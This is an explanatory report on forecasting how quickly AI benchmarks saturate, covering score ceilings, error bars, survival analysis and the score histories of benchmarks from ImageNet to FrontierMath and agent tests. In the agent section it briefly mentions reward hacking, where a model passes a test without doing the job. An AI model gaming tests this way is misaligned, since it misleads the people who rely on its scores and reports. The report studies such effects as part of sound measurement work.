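# Forecasting how quickly AI benchmarks saturate

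## What saturation means and what pushes scores up

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most well-known benchmarks consist of questions with an answer key or programming tasks that a computer can check. When a new model comes out, its developer and independent testers run it on these tasks and publish its score alongside those of its rivals. Many benchmarks eventually saturate, meaning that the best models all score near the top and nobody can reliably tell them apart by their scores. A benchmark's lifetime is the time from its release to that point. Anyone building or choosing a benchmark for future models needs to forecast its lifetime, and that forecast depends first on what counts as saturation.

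In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues describe a benchmark as data plus a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. The community matters here because saturation can't be observed without scores from researchers who run the test.

GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Domain experts wrote them so that a web search would not help much. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation of a free implementation, reproduces a question that gives the lifetimes of two quantum states. The model must pick which of four energy differences would let an experimenter distinguish the two levels, and it replies with a letter. Its score is the share of its answers that match the key, so 184 matches out of 198 is a score of 92.9%.

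### Floor, ceiling and headroom

On a four-option multiple-choice test, a model that guesses at random gets about a quarter of the questions right. This floor depends on the test. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a test with two equally common answers, where the floor is 50%. A score slightly above the floor overstates how much the model knows. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score on a four-option test is k + (1 − k)/4. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). By this formula, that score corresponds to knowing about 19% of the answers.

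A model can get a perfect score by answering correctly only if the answer key has no errors. Some questions are ambiguous and some keyed answers are wrong, so a model can lose points for correct answers. If four questions in a hundred are faulty, the highest score a model can earn by answering correctly is about 96%. A model that scores higher has either been lucky or learned to reproduce the question writers' mistakes.

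For most benchmarks, nobody has checked the items closely enough to know the ceiling, so researchers estimate it from the scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best scores up to December 2025 and uses the level at which each curve flattens as the estimate. This gives 94% for MMLU (a set of 14,042 college-level questions), 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for HumanEval (a set of programming exercises). The HumanEval estimate is impossible because scores can't exceed 100%. The GPQA Diamond estimate is too low, since Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed a top score of 96.3% by October 2026. The curves show where progress slowed, and scores can still rise past that level.

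Headroom is the distance between the best current score and the ceiling. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats a benchmark as dead on arrival if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends starting scores between 0.1% and 10%. Ofir Press, who created the software benchmark SWE-bench, would aim even lower, for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that a threefold improvement would still leave models at zero. Such a test would have the most headroom, but it couldn't rank models while they all scored zero.

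### How small a gap a test can resolve

Even a test with headroom may be too blunt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes thinking of the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its authors could have written. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. For a score s on n independent right-or-wrong questions, the typical size of that chance difference, the standard error, is

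√( s(1 − s) / n ).

The standard error of a 90% score on 198 questions is √(0.09/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about 85.8% to 94.2%. When two models both score around 90%, each score has its own error, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or about 3.0 points. The gap between them has to exceed roughly 5.9 points, or twelve questions, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

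The top three entries on Artificial Analysis' list stood at 96.3%, 96.1% and 95.3%, so first and third place were about two questions apart. (The first two entries were the same model, GPT-6 Astra, at different effort settings.) The problem is not limited to scores near the ceiling, since s(1 − s) is largest in the middle of the range. In December 2025 Inspect Evals reported 65.2% for GPT-5.1 and 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That 6.5-point gap is smaller than the 9 points the formula requires at those levels.

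Comparing two models question by question cancels part of the error, because models tend to find the same questions hard. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap needed to tell them apart at scores near 90% drops from 5.9 points to about 4.2. Asking each question several times averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are on the test. A longer test helps slowly, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Without question-by-question comparison, detecting a one-point gap near 90% takes about 6,900 questions.

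Groups of related questions can add to the uncertainty. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Published rankings often ignore this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model scores, re-analyses one public ranking and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models are not statistically significant.

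### Rival criteria for saturation

People who call a benchmark saturated may mean that models have passed a human baseline, crossed a fixed score such as 90%, come close to the ceiling, or become impossible to rank.

The human baseline is the easiest of these to quote but probably the least useful, because it depends on which humans are tested. Experts scored 65% on the full GPQA set, or 74% after discounting mistakes, and 69.7% on the Diamond subset; skilled non-experts with web access scored 34% on the full set. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. By that standard, GPT-4 had presumably already beaten the human baseline on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. Models' scores can also still differ widely after passing the human baseline. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*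 (2026) makes this point about optimization problems, such as improving another AI model through further training, where a human result is just another score to beat.

A fixed threshold is easier to apply. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* uses "above 90%" as its working threshold for saturation. But Moritz Hardt observes, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that absolute scores do not carry over even between similar datasets, while rankings of models often do. There is therefore little reason to expect 90% to mark the same stage on two different tests. A fixed threshold can also give a different result from the human baseline. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli cites a visual question-answering test on which the best system had reached 84.3%, which is above the human score of about 80%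 but below the 90% threshold.

In the same interview, Parli cites ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark, where the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the next year. The small gain may mean that accuracy was near a ceiling, or that researchers had moved on to other things.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, start from a benchmark's loss of ability to rank the top models. They test whether the gap between the best and fifth-best models exceeds 1.96 standard errors of the difference, and they also turn this comparison into a graded index. They consider a benchmark fully saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the ceiling.

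An invented benchmark shows how much the choice matters. It has 200 four-option questions, an expert baseline of 70% and an honest ceiling of 96%. The last column gives the smallest gap between first and fifth place that the test can detect without pairing.

| Date | Best score | Fifth-best score | Gap | Smallest resolvable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 (release) | 34% | 29% | 5 | 9.1 |
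| July 2023 | 52% | 40% | 12 | 9.7 |
| January 2024 | 71% | 55% | 16 | 9.3 |
| July 2024 | 84% | 71% | 13 | 8.1 |
| January 2025 | 91% | 82% | 9 | 6.6 |
| July 2025 | 93% | 89% | 4 | 5.6 |
| January 2026 | 95% | 93% | 2 | 4.7 |

The best model passes the experts after 12 months and crosses 90% after 24. The top five become indistinguishable near the ceiling after 30 months, and the best score comes within one point of the ceiling after 36. The benchmark's lifetime is therefore anywhere from one to three years, depending on the criterion. Even under a single criterion, the date can be uncertain. A question-by-question comparison with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the smallest resolvable gap in July 2025 to about four points, which makes that date a borderline case.

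In the first row of the table, from January 2023, the top five models were also statistically alike, but they scored around 30%, with more than 60 points of headroom. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The models may all lack the same skill, or the test may be too noisy or too short. Ott and colleagues add that record scores can stop rising because researchers lose interest. Scores on a stagnant benchmark can start rising again, as Akhtar and colleagues note happened when models that reason at length or use tools arrived. The difference between stagnation and saturation matters a lot to a forecaster, but it is hard to see in the data. True ceilings are mostly unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far as a stand-in. A cluster of equally poor models can therefore get the same high index as a cluster of nearly perfect ones.

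### The parts of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is everything that pushes scores up. One part of it is general progress, as developers train with more compute and find better methods. This progress is real ability, since the models also improve on questions that nobody has written yet. Training compute alone does not capture it. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review, describes auxiliary models and further training after the main run as ways to gain capability with less compute. As models improve, easy questions stop being informative first, so *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the useful share of a fixed test as shrinking with age. If every frontier model (one of the most capable at a given date) gets the same 170 of 198 questions right, only the other 28 can help rank them.

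Developers also train models on the kind of task a benchmark contains, without using its actual items. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models and found that those trained after November 2023 beat older ones with equal compute by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The lead disappeared once the researchers gave every model the same training on similar tasks. Hardt compares the problem to choosing between a better student and a worse one who prepared harder for the exam.

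A model optimized for a benchmark does learn something, and that is enough for a user who needs exactly the tasks it tests. But the score can mislead people who read it as a measure of something broader. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) calls this the "meaning gap". SWE-bench, for example, tests whether a model can resolve reported issues in existing software, but people can easily take a gain on it as a gain in coding generally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to look for the effect of such optimization by estimating each model's capability once from the benchmarks that laboratories optimized for and once from the rest, then comparing the two estimates.

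Repeated selection on the same test can raise a score without any change in ability. A developer who tries many versions of a model and publishes the best result selects partly for skill and partly for luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. On a 198-item test, the best of 27 equally good variants with a true score of 90% would score about 4 points too high if their errors were independent. The actual inflation would be smaller because variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

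Selection and training can also favour models that exploit quirks of the test. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) found that some high-scoring speech-recognition models reproduced a benchmark's official transcript even where the recording contradicted it, which does not help with transcribing new recordings.

Scores also rise when a model gets more computation or better tools during the test. In the Inspect Evals runs, Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9%, while GPT-5.1 took about two minutes and scored 65.2%. These are different models on different servers, so the times are weak evidence of how much of the gap came from longer reasoning. Gains from added computation or tools are real, but they depend on the model's setup and budget, and a user who pays for less may not get them.

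Leaked items, meaning test questions or close paraphrases of them in the training data, also push scores up. A model that has memorized an answer gets the question right without the ability it was meant to test. Some developers now check for overlap before they publish. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

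### Why lifetimes are hard to average

One problem with averaging how long benchmarks took to saturate is that many have not saturated yet. Medical studies face the same problem when some participants are still alive at the end. *Survival and time-to-event*, a programming tutorial, explains that for these participants the researcher has only a lower bound on the time to death.

Suppose half of all benchmarks saturate after one year and half after five, so the average is three years. A researcher who studies a batch three years after release finds that every saturated benchmark lasted one year. Averaging only those gives one year, and counting the rest as if they had saturated on the day of the study gives two. A sound method is to estimate, for each age, what share of the benchmarks that reached it lasted longer. Here, that method correctly shows that half were still unsaturated after three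 years, without assuming when they saturated.

The same error can produce a false trend. Any benchmark from early 2025 that had saturated by the end of 2026 lasted less than two years, whatever the typical lifetime is, so a list of recent benchmarks that have already saturated will always make lifetimes look short. Unfinished cases also make forecasts hard to check. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) points out that these cases have no true value to compare a prediction with.

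Only 51% of the 3,765 computer vision and language processing benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from three or more points in time, so about half had too few to trace a rise in scores. The most-used 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. For benchmarks taken from developers' reports, Akhtar and colleagues required at least five appearances in those reports, and they acknowledge that their sample may over-represent widely adopted tests.

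Focusing on famous benchmarks could bias the average time to saturation in either direction. Famous benchmarks attract the most optimization pressure, which should make them saturate sooner. But a benchmark also needs time to become famous, and one that saturated within months may never have become well known. ImageNet supported improvements in image recognition for nearly a decade, which is a large part of why people still mention it.

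## How long question-and-answer benchmarks lasted, from ImageNet to Humanity's Last Exam

The table shows how long after release it took for a model to pass the human baseline and to reach 90% on nine well-known question-and-answer benchmarks. ImageNet has two rows because researchers score it in two ways. A dash means the benchmark has no human score.

| Benchmark | Released | Best score at release | Human baseline | Time to pass it | Time to reach 90% | Later top score |
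|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, five guesses | 2010 | 72% | 94.9% | nearly 5 years (Feb 2015) | 4 years (2014) | 97.7% (2017) |
| ImageNet, one guess | 2010 | 53% | – | – | about 10 years (by 2021) | 91.1% (2022) |
| GLUE | Apr 2018 | 69 | 87.1 | 14 months (Jun 2019) | 20 months (Dec 2019) | 91.3 (2022) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71 | 89.8 | 20 months (Jan 2021) | 20 months (Jan 2021) | 91.3 (2022) |
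| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% (estimate) | 39 months (Dec 2023) | 39 months (Dec 2023) | 92.3% (2024) |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | 40% (student), 90% (medallist) | 15 months (Jun 2022), 42 months (Sep 2024) | 42 months (Sep 2024) | 97.3% (Jan 2025) |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 55% | – | – | 17 months (Mar 2023) | 96.4% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 39% | 69.7% | 10 months (Sep 2024) | 24 months (Nov 2025) | 96.3% (Oct 2026) |
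| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | 13.4% | – | – | **not ended** after 14 months | 44.7% (Apr 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | 5% | – | – | 11 to 14 months (mid-2026) | 97.6% (Sep 2026) |

### Image recognition and language understanding, 2010 to 2021

In the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. The winner got 72% right in 2010 and 74% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a deep convolutional network, a neural network that detects the same small visual patterns anywhere in an image, and reached 85%. The runner-up, which used older methods, got 74%. Almost everyone switched to deep networks, and accuracy rose more evenly, to 88% in 2013 and 93% in 2014. Microsoft researchers passed the human baseline in February 2015.

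That baseline came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on the categories, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 94.9% right. A second annotator labelled 258 images and got 88%. Models took nearly five years to pass Karpathy's score, but about three to pass the second annotator's.

The scoring rule matters even more. Stanford HAI's 91% figure for 2021 measures accuracy with a single guess, which is much harder than with five because the categories include over a hundred breeds of dog. On the same kind of images, models reached 90% in four years with five guesses and in about ten years with one guess, so people who recall ImageNet as lasting a decade are referring to single-guess accuracy.

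GLUE, released in April 2018, averages scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best initial score was 69. Two months later OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8, and in October Google's BERT scored 80.5. Both models were pretrained on a large body of ordinary text and then trained briefly on each task. In May 2019 Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman published a human baseline of 87.1, using crowd workers who had only short instructions and a few examples. By early July a model had scored 88.4. GLUE therefore lasted 14 months by this criterion, though it had no firm human baseline for the first 13.

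Much of the same team had already released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, in May 2019. BERT-based systems started at about 71, against a human score of 89.8. Within five months Google's T5, a larger pretrained model, had reached 88.9. No model passed the human baseline until January 2021, when a Microsoft model scored 90.3, although extending the earlier trend would have predicted this within weeks of T5's result. The last point took almost three times as long to gain as the first seventeen, and no new paradigm came between the T5 and Microsoft scores.

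### MMLU, school mathematics and GPQA Diamond

MMLU tests knowledge across 57 subjects, from law to genetics. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores then rose to 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. Most of the improvement came from larger models and more training data.

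MMLU has two human baselines. Crowd workers without special knowledge scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten when the benchmark came out. MMLU's creators estimated the expert baseline at 89.8%, largely from the results of strong candidates in the original exams. Google's Gemini Ultra passed the expert baseline in December 2023 with 90.04%, but only by generating 32 answers to each question and looking for a consensus. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), passed it with single answers in September 2024. MMLU therefore lasted 39 or 48 months, depending on how much computation counts as fair. Lee estimates that the highest achievable score is near 93% because some questions are faulty, and notes that companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

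Two mathematics benchmarks from 2021 show how much difficulty affects how long a benchmark lasts. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MATH of harder competition problems. MATH came out seven months before GSM8K and lasted 25 months longer. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, when large models still got only about half of MATH right. GPT-4o had reached 77% on MATH by May 2024, and o1 scored 95% on a 500-problem sample of MATH that September.

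MATH's human baseline rests on 20 problems that university students attempted by hand in an hour. A student who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. With so few problems, the medallist's 90% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Models passed the first student after 15 months and the medallist after 42, so the date they reached "human level" varies by more than two years depending on which student is the baseline.

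GPQA Diamond came out in November 2023, about ten months before the first reasoning models. GPT-4o scored 51% on it in May 2024, and o1 scored 77% in September, above the 69.7% scored by experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, describes "a big spike around o1" on its podcast but dates saturation to winter 2025, two years after the benchmark's release. Scores rose 26 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1, then took more than a year to rise another 13.

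Burnham says the benchmark lasted this long partly because of the effort put into it. Its creators paid experts to write the questions and other experts to answer and review them, which let the creators confirm that a chemistry question was hard for a physicist. Burnham adds that some mathematics tests people had thought were hard were completely saturated when o1 came out. GPQA Diamond stayed in use for some time after its scores had stopped separating the best models. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its index of model intelligence only on September 4, 2026, almost three years after the benchmark's release, citing saturation.

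*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves to these rises, using between seven and ten record scores per benchmark and penalizing the curves for their extra parameters. The line fits MATH best and an S-curve fits GPQA Diamond best, both by clear margins. For GSM8K and MMLU, the margins are about one point on the measure of fit, too small to favor any shape. All three shapes are smooth, so a good fit can't rule out a jump. On GPQA Diamond, the S-curve fits well even though half of the total rise came in those four months of 2024.

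### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

By 2024, the creators of new benchmarks were deliberately making them too hard for existing models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the journal paper on Humanity's Last Exam, explains that they did so because models had passed 90% on MMLU and similar tests, which left little to measure. The exam has 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the organizers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026).

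This filter lowers the first scores more than the difficulty of the questions alone would. If a model answers a question correctly only some of the time, the filter keeps the question when the model happens to get it wrong. The same model would therefore score above zero on a second run without having improved. This effect accounts for some of the early rise in scores on any benchmark built this way.

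Lee gives the best score on Humanity's Last Exam as 13.4% at release, by OpenAI's o3-mini, and 44.7% in April 2026, by Google's Gemini 3.1, a gain of about two points a month. A straight line through the two scores would reach 90% around the end of 2027, but SuperGLUE shows that straight-line forecasts can be wrong, and progress in AI has sped up since April. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* had moved the exam to its list of legacy evaluations and was using a version called HLE-Diamond in its index. Testers also retire benchmarks for reasons other than saturation, such as faulty questions, so the move does not show that the best models had saturated the exam.

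FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI released it on November 7, 2024, after commissioning problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 recounts its history in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The first 300 problems came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate exercises to questions a doctoral student might explore. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians involved, thought the hardest tier might remain difficult for models for several years.

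A human baseline for FrontierMath is hard to get because the problems take so long to solve. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. In spring 2025, within half a year of the benchmark's release, Epoch gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of mathematicians and students. The average team solved 19%, while OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%. However, few of the team members can have been specialists in the branch a given problem came from.

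As reasoning models improved, Epoch added a fourth tier on July 11, 2025, with 50 problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers had distilled from short research projects. The best model scored about 5%. All models together had solved three problems, with the help of correct but unjustified assumptions. Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. 量子位 reports that fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to the intended one.

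Part of the rise came from corrections to the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43. If all 19 had wrong answer keys, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62% on the original 50. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%.

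Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private. Astra's score corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41, and Fable 5's to 37. With so few problems, two scores this high would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The gap between the two models is about seven points, which is too small to rank them.

Epoch has since turned to problems that no human has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two and the other four models solved none.

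### Do lifetimes keep shrinking?

The benchmarks between ImageNet and FrontierMath Tier 4 in the table did not saturate steadily faster. GLUE and SuperGLUE both reached 90 in 20 months, MMLU took 39 months and MATH took 42, then GSM8K took 17 and GPQA Diamond took 24. The two ends of the table do seem to support the common view, as described by Epoch's podcast host, that most benchmarks now saturate within months and only the really good ones last a year or two.

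The eight finished benchmarks form 28 pairs. The later benchmark took less time after release to reach 90% in 19 of them, more time in 8, and the same time in one, using top-5 accuracy for ImageNet. If release order had nothing to do with lifetime, an imbalance at least that large would still occur about one time in five. The apparent trend toward shorter lifetimes also depends on the first and last entries, ImageNet and Tier 4. Without them, the later benchmark lasted longer in 8 of the remaining 15 pairs and shorter in 6.

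The times to pass the human baseline show no clearer trend. GPQA Diamond had the shortest, at 10 months, but MMLU took 39 months, longer than the earlier GLUE, which took 14. The human baselines also range from crowd workers with brief instructions to a gold medallist, so a change in lifetime may only reflect a change in who set the baseline.

The count of pairs also leaves out Humanity's Last Exam because it has not yet saturated. This omission makes recent benchmarks look more short-lived than they are. The exam is six months older than Tier 4, but it was less than halfway to 90% when Tier 4 was months from saturating.

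The trend is much clearer in the speed at which scores rise, which has increased. On the way to 90%, the best ImageNet score, with five guesses allowed, rose by about 0.4 points a month. Scores rose by about one point a month on GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, and by about two on MATH, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and, up to April 2026, Humanity's Last Exam. On Tier 4 they rose by at least six points a month, helped by the repairs. Points on different tests are not equivalent, and Lee notes that there is no obvious way to convert between them, but the increase is too large and too regular to dismiss.

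Models improved faster on newer benchmarks, but benchmark lifetimes did not shrink in proportion, because creators chose tests with lower starting scores. GLUE and SuperGLUE began with scores around 70, MMLU and GPQA Diamond around 40, and Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath below 15. These lower starting scores offset much of the faster progress, but a score can't start below zero. Once models gain six points a month, even a test that begins at zero reaches 90% in 15 months, unless its tasks vary so widely in difficulty that scores climb more slowly.

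Burnham sees saturation coming in waves, one around GPT-4, one with reasoning models and one with the coding agents of the past year. By this account, a benchmark's lifetime also depends a good deal on how soon after its release the next big change in AI comes, which is hard to predict from the benchmark's own scores. GLUE came out six months before BERT, while ImageNet ran for two years before anyone entered a deep network, and its scores hardly moved in that time. GPQA Diamond shows that a single wave may use up only half of a benchmark's headroom and leave the rest for later models.

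### High scores and consistent answers

A model that scores 97% still gets about one question in thirty wrong, and the score alone does not show whether it fails on the same questions every time or on different ones. The difference matters to someone who relies on the model every day. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two cases with 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the same task.

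Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. For the stricter score, they calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct, then multiply these chances across the four prompts in a family. If a model answers one prompt correctly in five of six runs, its ordinary score on that prompt is 83%. Only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four answers leave out the wrong one, so its stricter score is 33%. If it answers the other three prompts correctly every time, its ordinary score for the family is 96%, but its stricter score is still 33%.

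The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on single tries. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra grew from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 points on the stricter measure.

With a single-try score of 97.8%, Astra would have had only about a 70% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right if its errors had fallen at random. It did much better because its errors fell mostly on the same few prompts. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right and half from prompts on which its answers varied. Among the top 12 models, most failing families had only one prompt that caused trouble. A model that failed one prompt was only slightly more likely than usual to fail a similar one, so users can't easily learn which tasks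 to avoid.

These figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it at least once, and they filtered the variants in a similar way. People also made mistakes. Four people tried each starting prompt with pen and paper, and on those that made the final set they were right 90.8% of the time. All four were right on 86 of the 136, or 63%. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to answer the same prompt repeatedly, so the human score on the stricter measure is unknown, and it may well be lower than that of the best models.

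Errors of visual perception, mostly miscounted objects and misread positions or directions, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. More reasoning hardly helps with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

The change of scoring rule also affects how long the benchmark lasts. On single tries, first and fifth place were 2.2 points apart, slightly less than the margin of error, so by that score Humanity's First Exam was close to saturated at release. On the stricter score, they were 11.9 points apart, with a margin of error of about 8. The same questions had headroom left under the harder rule, as ImageNet's did when models got one guess instead of five. Testers could apply the stricter rule to older benchmarks by running each question several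 times, but would first have to remove faulty questions, because one wrong answer key makes a whole group of related questions count as a failure.

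## How long agent benchmarks last

An agent benchmark gives a model tasks that take many steps, whereas a GPQA Diamond question needs only a single letter in reply. The model works through a scaffold, a program that lets it use tools such as a command line or a browser, shows it the result of each action and prompts it for the next one. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of 89 command-line tasks. In one, the model has to speed up a slow database query. It can look through the files, rewrite the query and try it out. When it stops, a test runs the final query and passes it if it is fast enough.

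Each task needs its own computer environment and usually its own grading program, which can take more work to create than the task itself. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the creators of OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, spent twice as much effort on each task's grader as on the task. Running the tests is also expensive because an agent can use a lot of computation before it produces anything to grade, so *EarlyEval* (2026) proposes stopping a run once its outcome is predictable.

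*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs each task six times per model, about 1,000 runs in all. This takes a day in theory, but usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and reviewers must check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where a model passes the test without doing the job.

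Because tasks are expensive, agent benchmarks tend to have few of them, which limits how well they can rank models. If two agents score around 70% on 89 tasks and nobody compares their results task by task, the standard error formula implies that they must be more than 13 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The scaffold also affects scores. When METR moved its tests to new software, two of five models did significantly worse on the same tasks.

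### Scores on three agent benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 reported issues from open-source software projects. An agent must change the code so that a set of tests passes. When OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, GPT-4o solved 33% of the issues. A commenter in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at roughly 64% in April 2025 and roughly 75% that August. In April 2026, the top ten entries on the official leaderboard solved between 76% and 80%.

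To see how well the leaderboard ranks agents, Dong and colleagues work down the list and start a new tier whenever an agent is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. In September 2024, the top ten agents' scores spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. Since March 2025 the top ten have formed only one or two tiers, and by September 2026 their scores spanned 3.6 points. The benchmark lost much of its power to rank the leaders about seven months after release, when the best score was still near 64%. Developers kept reporting scores on it for another year, and the last flagship model card to include it appeared in April 2026. OpenAI has dropped it, partly because of faulty tests and leaked answers.

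The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified together solve 91% of the tasks, so a single agent could still gain at least 11 percentage points. By this measure, the benchmark is closer to stagnation than to saturation. The published scores are also too high. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions, which would lower a score of 78% to about 64%.

Within about a year of its release in November 2025, Terminal-Bench 2.0 could not rank its leaders. Its creators reported early in 2026 that the best agents scored below 65%. When Dong and colleagues analysed the leaderboard later that year, they found no significant difference between any two of the top ten.

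The Remote Labor Index is not yet saturated. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025 and reported a best score of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The best score has risen by about three points a month, faster than on Humanity's Last Exam, but it is still less than halfway to 100%. Anthropic's table puts GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 at about 21%, roughly 20 points below Fable 5.2. That gap is more than five times the range of the top ten scores on SWE-bench Verified.

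Longer score histories are hard to assemble because developers keep changing what they report. Dong and colleagues examined 57 model cards from seven developers and found that only a third of the agent results were comparable with those for the developer's previous flagship model. In the rest, the benchmark, its version, the subset of tasks or the scaffold had changed.

### METR's time horizon

A three-point gain on the Remote Labor Index is not the same amount of progress as a three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified. METR's time horizon is an attempt to measure agents in human working time, a unit that carries over between sets of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model can complete it.

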